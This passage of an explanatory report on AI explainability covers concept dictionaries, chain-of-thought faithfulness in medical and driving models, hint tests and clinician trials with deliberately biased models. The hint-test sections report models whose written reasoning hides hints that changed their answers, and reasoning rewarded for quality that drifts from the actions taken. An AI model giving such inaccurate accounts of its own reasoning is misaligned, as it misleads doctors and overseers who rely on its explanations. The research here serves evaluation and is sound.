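| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results count less against normal dictionaries than they seem to, because some of the "random" dictionaries could still learn a good deal. In the version that reconstructed almost as well as normal dictionaries, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. That is enough to give it an overlap of about 0.6 with a true direction, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in such a large space. Still, the results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence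 that an entry is real. A hospital offered a labelled dictionary should ask how a partly random one scored on the same tests.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models. Neuronpedia hosts replications by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

### Concepts a model can put into words

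Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the labelling problem by looking for directions that already correspond to words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

1. For one layer, calculate how a small change in the activations would change the activations in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*.
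2. Multiply the activations for a new prompt by *J*, which estimates their usual effect on the final layer.
3. Use the model's own last step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and read off the highest.

The list contains words that the activations tend to make the model output, immediately or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", although the model answered only "8". When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated concept produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

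Only about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, so the list is much easier to read than a dictionary with millions of entries. But they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest directions at each token to test which tasks depend on them. When suppression was strongest, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification stayed about the same.

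A word on the list may also have no effect on the answer. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared on the list for every task. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it kept writing in Spanish after the same swap when the task was to continue the passage. A doctor who saw "pneumonia" on such a list would therefore need someone to run the swap before treating it as a reason for the model's answer.

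The basic method reads only single tokens, so it can miss medical terms that the model splits into several pieces, although the paper describes extensions for longer words and phrases. The method also requires a model that produces words. It could suit a model that writes radiology reports, but not an X-ray network whose only outputs are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because that network has no other words for the features it detects.

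## Using the model's written reasoning

A doctor can ask a language model why it suggested pneumonia and get an answer in the medical terms she would use herself. This is easier than methods that require someone to label a dictionary or collect images of a concept. But the explanation may not accurately describe the model's activations, because it is another output of the same opaque network, which was trained to write likely and well-rated text.

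### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If it writes "Pneumonia, because the lower right lung is cloudy", the words after "Pneumonia" can't have influenced the diagnosis, although they may still give the real reason for it.

If the model writes about the cloudy lung first, that sentence becomes part of the input from which it computes the diagnosis. Researchers call writing out the steps before the answer *chain-of-thought* reasoning. The text can then affect the diagnosis, but it may not, because the model still has the X-ray and may take the diagnosis straight from the image. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a simple check in which researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes.

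Developers can also train a model to write better medical justifications. *Clinical-R1* (2025) rewards a model for citing findings from the patient's case and for giving specific reasons to reject other diagnoses. The paper uses "faithful" to mean consistent with the case and with medical knowledge. A doctor can more easily check such a justification against the patient's record, but it doesn't show whether the cited findings led the model to its diagnosis.

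### How a driving model learns to write reasons

The British company Wayve released LINGO-1 in 2023, promising in an announcement carried by Business Wire that it would explain driving decisions in natural language. Its successor, LINGO-2, also drives. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, it is a language model that receives camera images, the car's speed and its route, and produces both a trajectory and a commentary. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* reports that it was the first model of its kind tested on public roads. *SimLingo* (2025), a research project with ties to Wayve, warns that a model's answers about driving can be inconsistent with how it drives, so it adds a training task in which the model must turn instructions into matching actions.

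NVIDIA has published more detail about its own model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained text and action together:

1. Annotators watch two seconds of video and note anything that might affect the car's next decision, such as a stopped truck. They do this before they see what happens next, so that they don't cite a future event as a cause.
2. They watch the next six seconds, choose the car's decision from a fixed list, and write a short text linking it to the causes. Models such as GPT-5 label most of the 700,000 video segments in a similar way.
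3. The driving model learns to continue a sequence that consists of the images, the car's recent motion, the text and the path. The path has 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature, which makes 128 tokens.
4. A second network learns to draw a smooth path from the first network's stored activations for the images, the motion and the text.
5. In a final stage, the model produces several texts and paths for the same scene, and training makes the ones with the highest rewards more likely.

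The third step minimises −log P(text, path | scene), which equals

−log P(text | scene) − log P(path | scene, text)

The second term is small whenever the model gives the right path a high probability, whether it based the path on the text or only on the scene. If the images contain everything the model needs, it can predict the path without using its own text, and the term will be no larger. NVIDIA acknowledges that this step doesn't force the text and the path to agree.

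The final stage therefore includes a reward for agreement. Software converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the manoeuvre stated in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match. It is 0 if either doesn't, or if the software can't identify a decision in the text. NVIDIA tested several combinations of rewards on a small version of the model:

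| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its written reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the text improved but matched the model's driving less often. Someone who read only the text would have thought the model had become easier to understand.

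The rise to 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because the rule that measures agreement also set the reward in training. The rule also checks only the manoeuvre, not the reason given for it. "Slow down for the pedestrian" gets full marks if the car slows down, even if the network was reacting to a shadow.

### Changing the text and watching the car

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on the text by editing the text of four driving models while leaving the camera images unchanged. In one test they rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the path moved on average and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images.

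| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |

Alpamayo-1.5, released in 2026, responded most to the rewritten decision, but its path moved only a fifth as far as it did without the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning, though ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

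A model isn't always at fault when editing its written reasoning has little effect on its output. If an investigator replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a good driving model should still stop, because the pedestrian is visible. But the stop then doesn't depend on the original sentence, so the investigator can't treat that sentence as its cause.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their driving. When AutoVLA's text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The figures for Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 were 71 of 155 and 59 of 121, no better than chance. The comparison may understate how well the Alpamayo models' text matches their driving, because NVIDIA's labels define a "nudge" as a temporary shift. A car that nudges right around a truck and then follows a bend to the left ends up on the left.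 The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had also not been through the final training stage with the agreement reward, although Alpamayo-1.5 had been through reinforcement learning.

AutoVLA's text matched its path 93% of the time, but rewriting the decision in the text barely changed the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow it without either affecting the other.

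The text did better in a different test. When a model named an object as its reason, such as a parked truck, the researchers erased that object from the camera images and ran the model again. The new text no longer cited it, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre that the new text described.

Other studies also find a weak link between a model's written reasoning and how it drives. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found only minor differences in planning scores. Removing information about the car's motion and route made the scores much worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5 drove almost the same path whether the inserted text called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. This result is stronger than the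 one Manalu and colleagues obtained for the same model, so it is still unclear whether the model's text has a small effect or none.

In *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), NVIDIA nevertheless promotes Alpamayo as a model that explains its decisions for "transparency and safety auditing". These results don't support using its written explanations that way without further checks.

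*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes better training labels. A rule-based planner chooses the path, and software turns the planner's record of constraints and safety checks into written reasoning, so the labels accurately describe the planner. But a network that learns to imitate both the reasoning and the path could still produce them independently, so it would need the same tests.

### The hint test

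A hint test can reveal whether a model's text leaves out something that changed its answer. *CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful version:

1. Ask questions and keep those that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Count the answers that change to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of those come with text that mentions the hint's influence.

If 40 of 100 answers change to the hinted one, and the written reasoning for 10 of those 40 mentions the hint, the disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 answers are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on them.

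*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), the best-known earlier experiment with such hints, found that a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". Wrong hints led ChatGPT to change 72% of its answers to the hinted option, Claude 77% and Gemini 82%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint.

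Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but that figure includes the 23% of cases in which the answer didn't change. Among the 77% in which the answer did change, the disclosure rate could be anywhere from 36% (28/77), if every unchanged answer came with a mention, to 66% (51/77), if none did. The team searched for mentions with a program that could miss subtle ones, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

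A doctor might well write "I think this is gallstones" in her prompt, though she is unlikely to type "the correct answer is B". If the model bases its answer on her guess and then justifies it from the textbook, she may mistake that answer for an independent second opinion.

Models trained to reason at length before answering may be more faithful in their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without that training, but those tests used only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. Disclosure rates also depend on what counts as a mention. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a lenient standard that accepts phrases like "B seems to be what is expected". A stricter judge would reject that phrase because it doesn't tell the reader that the prompt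 contained a hint. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of the previous model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that text which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the researchers sampled 16 texts per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%. But if each text independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance across 16 texts would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. A doctor normally reads one text, and in that case would usually see no mention of the hint. Sampling more texts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata.

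### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A stronger reply from defenders of written reasoning is that hints make a question too easy. A model can copy the hinted answer, so it doesn't need written reasoning to reach it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended written reasoning in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, which may be too few to add up 24 hourly measurements of a patient's fluid intake in one step. If it writes a running total, it can use that total in the next step. Changing a written total from 900 to 800 should then lower the final answer by 100, and anyone can test whether it does.

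The evidence fits this explanation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that reasoning was less faithful on easier versions of addition problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that reasoning is largely unnecessary on easier datasets and reports that adding a hint made most of a small model's steps uninformative.

But many medical questions may not be hard in this sense. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step, then blanked out one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. That is a lower limit on how much the quoted facts matter, because a diagnosis may rest on two findings that are each sufficient, so that deleting either one changes nothing. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found on 150 exam questions that explanations for correct answers were often less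 faithful than those for wrong ones. One would expect this if a model simply recognises a familiar case.

Most driving doesn't require written reasoning either. When NVIDIA trained its small model to write reasons, the error in its predicted paths fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on difficult ones. The model without text was therefore nearly as good, and the reply applies at most to the difficult scenes. Writing also takes about 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each decision, so the text has to be short.

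### How to use written reasons

A doctor can use a written justification as a list of claims to check. If it mentions a raised white cell count, she can look up the count, and the check is useful whether or not the count influenced the model. She should give the model the case before telling it what she suspects. A military analyst can likewise use a written reason for a target to decide which part of the video to examine.

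Engineers can search driving logs for moments when the text and the path don't match. If the text is "Stop for the pedestrian" but the car accelerates steadily, there is a fault, even if nobody yet knows which output is wrong. Investigators can use the text to decide what to test first, for example by erasing the pedestrian from the recording and running the model again. They shouldn't record the reason given in the text as the cause of a crash until such a test supports it.

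If a model's written reasoning mentions an improper reason, such as a hint or a hospital's marker, someone should investigate. Reasoning that mentions only proper reasons is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the models in the hint tests often gave only proper reasons when a hint had changed their answer. A hospital or carmaker that wants to rely on written reasoning for more than spotting improper reasons has to run these tests on its own model and task, and repeat them after each update. It also has to find out whether fluent reasoning makes people accept wrong answers (see "Testing whether explanations help people catch errors").

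## Testing whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. Scrambling a network's parameters can show whether a heat map depends on what the network learned, but not whether a radiologist using the map will notice that the network is wrong. To find that out, researchers deliberately put a fault in a model before giving it to people.

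### How to run a planted-flaw test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heat maps would help its radiologists catch a network that recognises collapsed lungs by an irrelevant mark.

1. An engineer pastes a small hospital tag onto every training X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and trains a network on the result. She trains another network on the original images.
2. She adds the tag to 200 X-rays that the flawed network calls healthy. If 180 of them change to "collapsed lung", the network relies on the tag. The sound network should hardly react.
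3. She makes heat maps for both networks.
4. She assigns radiologists at random to see either the networks' answers alone or the answers with heat maps, and doesn't mention the tag.
5. She asks them to diagnose the patients, to predict what the network will answer next, or to say whether they would use it.
6. She compares the groups, and counts the cases where the network was right separately from those where it was wrong.

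The comparison group sees only the system's answers, as in DARPA's user tests. A test could also include a group that gets fake explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a check in which researchers shuffled the explanation's scores among the patient's data without telling the doctors. If doctors find shuffled explanations as convincing as real ones, they are not responding to the content of the explanations.

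### What people do with a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues (a text tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background) in networks that read hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They called a network flawed if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its answers to the class paired with that cue, and sound if every cue they tried switched fewer than 10%.

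When an image contained the tag, heat maps for the flawed networks usually highlighted it, but so did many heat maps for sound networks. The team scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. On the dog photographs, maps from plain gradients scored 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for the network that ignored the tag, so an engineer who trusted these maps might have rejected the wrong network. None of the methods worked reliably on the blur, which has no outline to highlight.

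The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some people were told that the network might rely on a false cue and others were not. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
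|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept test clearly rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are ineffective at revealing an unknown one. The results in the table are slightly better for explanations than that conclusion suggests. Even without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed network 3, a point below the sound one, while people who saw neither rated the two the same. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital is unlikely to withdraw a network because its staff are undecided.

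*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation method on this task. A good score would show that the explanations contain the information needed to detect a shortcut, but researchers would still have to test whether people detect it.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

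*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical test. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each was meant to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's predictions. The researchers chose at random which clinicians also saw heat maps.

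One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Another biased model predicted heart failure in overweight people, and its heat maps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Anyone who understood the heat maps could therefore have seen the flaw in each model.

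| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study shows that the maps left most of the loss in place, even though the flaw was visible in them, but it doesn't prove that they were useless. A hospital can't assume that its doctors will recognise a bad reason just because the software displays it.

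These were written cases, and clinicians at a bedside might be more careful or more rushed. Heat maps also show this flaw poorly, because clinicians have to infer from a bright patch over a rib that the model is basing its prediction on the patient's age. A line of text explaining this might have worked better.

### A readable model can hide its mistakes too

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether this helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted inputs. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but everyone got essentially the same predictions, so any difference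 in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box followed theirs, although everyone would have done better by following their model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The effect was small. Based on the reported statistics, seeing the weights explained about 1% of the variation in the corrections. But the effect appeared again when the experiment was repeated with 750 new people and lower prices.

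The later experiments suggest that this happened because the weights took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected the readable model better when they had written down their own estimates before seeing it. A doctor who studies seven conditions in a rule list might similarly overlook something odd about the patient.

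The result is evidence against the assumption that a user looking at a single case will spot what the developers missed. It may not carry over to medicine, because the participants were not professionals and were estimating prices rather than making diagnoses. The readable pneumonia model is still beneficial, since its developers had time to study every curve before anyone used it.

### When accepting more advice does harm

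Explanations also persuade people, an effect that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In their experiments, 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, who learned after each review whether they had been right.

For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When LIME was used to highlight the words that most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average changed little.

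The arithmetic is simple for a yes/no diagnosis, where rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer. Suppose that without explanations, doctors accept 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors diagnose this many correctly:

| Model's error rate | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
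|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 790 | 875 | +85 |
| 20% | 760 | 800 | +40 |
| 40% | 720 | 700 | −20 |

In the 20% row, the model is right about 800 patients and wrong about 200. Without explanations, doctors accept 640 right answers and reject 120 wrong ones, for a total of 760 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 720 right answers and reject 80 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

If explanations raise accuracy by *g* points when the model is right and lower it by *h* points when the model is wrong, they help overall as long as the model's error rate is below *g* / (*g* + *h*). Here the threshold is 10 / (10 + 20), or one third. A hospital could therefore find that explanations help on its own X-rays, but do harm by using the same software at another site where the model is wrong more than a third of the time.

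The limit also falls if each extra mistake caused by wrong advice does more harm than each extra right answer does good. If the harm is five times the good, the limit becomes 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9%.

This is also why explanations did so well in earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations about 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not it helps them understand the AI.

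In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps than without them for both the standard and the biased model, which doesn't fit this pattern. The heat maps didn't prevent overreliance, but there is no sign that they increased it.

### Newer medical trials

Written explanations may be more persuasive than heat maps. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, led by Xuhai Xu and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if a language model also explained it. When the AI was right, the explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer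 alone did. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% when they saw only the AI's answer and by 17.7% when they also saw a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

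A trial with radiologists seems more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 in different formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

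However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it didn't, so part of the gain may come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. The advantage was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though that comparison had less data. A clean test would attach different explanations to the same diagnosis.

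In the same trial, radiologists often accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnosis when it came with a list of alternatives, which doctors use to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. When the first of five ranked diagnoses was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. Those shown other formats followed wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases. GPT-4's wrong answers differed between formats, so these figures are not strictly comparable.

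Reviews of the field find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, counted 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, but it is enough to rule out the idea that explanations reliably help.

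### Feedback may make the difference

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that most experiments never give people a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Of the 74 studies they reanalysed, only ten told participants the right answer after each case. When people using an AI got explanations without this feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better.

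The second figure is based on only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. A positive score also doesn't mean that the explanations helped. The participants in the beer experiment got feedback and outperformed the AI, but they did just as well without highlighted words.

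Still, the idea fits the other results. Explanations seem to help when people have an independent way to judge them, such as medical training, a warning about a particular cue or experience of the model's past mistakes. On the book reviews, for instance, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to be wary. Explanations seem to help least when the reader has to identify an unknown flaw from a single case.

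### Trust, prediction and decisions are different results

A company can truthfully report that doctors like its explanations without knowing whether the doctors make better decisions. The main experiments measured different things:

| Study | Opinion of the model | Predicting its output | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Willingness to recommend it | Not measured | Not measured |
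| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Confidence in its predictions | Error in guessing its estimate | Error in final price |
| Bansal and colleagues | Rated usefulness | Not measured | Share of right answers |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Diagnostic accuracy |

These results can differ within one experiment. On the beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when an expert had chosen the highlighted words, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy. In the apartment experiments, people were best at predicting the output of the short, readable model, but they didn't make better use of it. DARPA's radiologists could also predict an algorithm's answer better than the patient's condition.

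*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar contrast between studies. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and clarity, but the survey could not show whether the maps improved accuracy. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

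### What an acceptance test should require

Buyers of an explanation tool should ask for a test with its intended users in which some of the system's advice is wrong and some users see no explanations. The results should show separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because the average can hide a harmful effect. If explanations reduce the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40%, a test needs about 95 wrong-advice decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if each person makes several of the decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

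**In a hospital**, the test should use the hospital's own patients and include a flaw that could plausibly occur there, such as a network that responds to chest tubes. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* is a realistic example. Doctors examined six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and patient data, and prescribed fluids and blood pressure drugs. The AI's recommendations were sometimes unsafe. The hospital should accept the explanations only if they improve decisions overall at the error rate it has measured for the network, and preferably also at twice that rate. If they don't, it can still use the network without showing the explanations. It should also tell doctors which diagnoses proved correct, so that they can learn when to doubt the network.

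**In a car**, explanations for a safety driver should be judged by whether she takes over in time. The CW-Net study measured only whether people gave up a mistaken belief about the car. A developer could test takeovers by planting a fault in a driving simulator, for example by making the software ignore people who cross away from a crosswalk. Some drivers would study explanations of the software's behaviour before the drive, some would see them on a screen during it, and others would get only a warning sound. The developer should record how early they brake and how long they look away from the road. For engineers, the test is whether those given explanations are better at finding the planted fault in a set of logs within a fixed time than colleagues who have only the sensor recordings and driving commands.

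**In a command post**, crews should work under the time limits of a real attack, with some decoys and some friendly aircraft that the software labels as missiles. The test has to count both the friendly aircraft they fire at and the real missiles they let through, because a display that makes crews doubt everything would improve only the first number. The share of wrong labels should be realistic. If half the "missiles" in an exercise are friendly, the crew will quickly learn to be suspicious, but may not stay so in a war where most labels are right. At the rate of Patriot's engagements in 2003, when two of eleven targets were friendly, a group would have to judge about 520 missile labels to see 95 wrong ones. The military would need to spread these over many crews and shifts, and keep the crews from learning in advance which labels are wrong.
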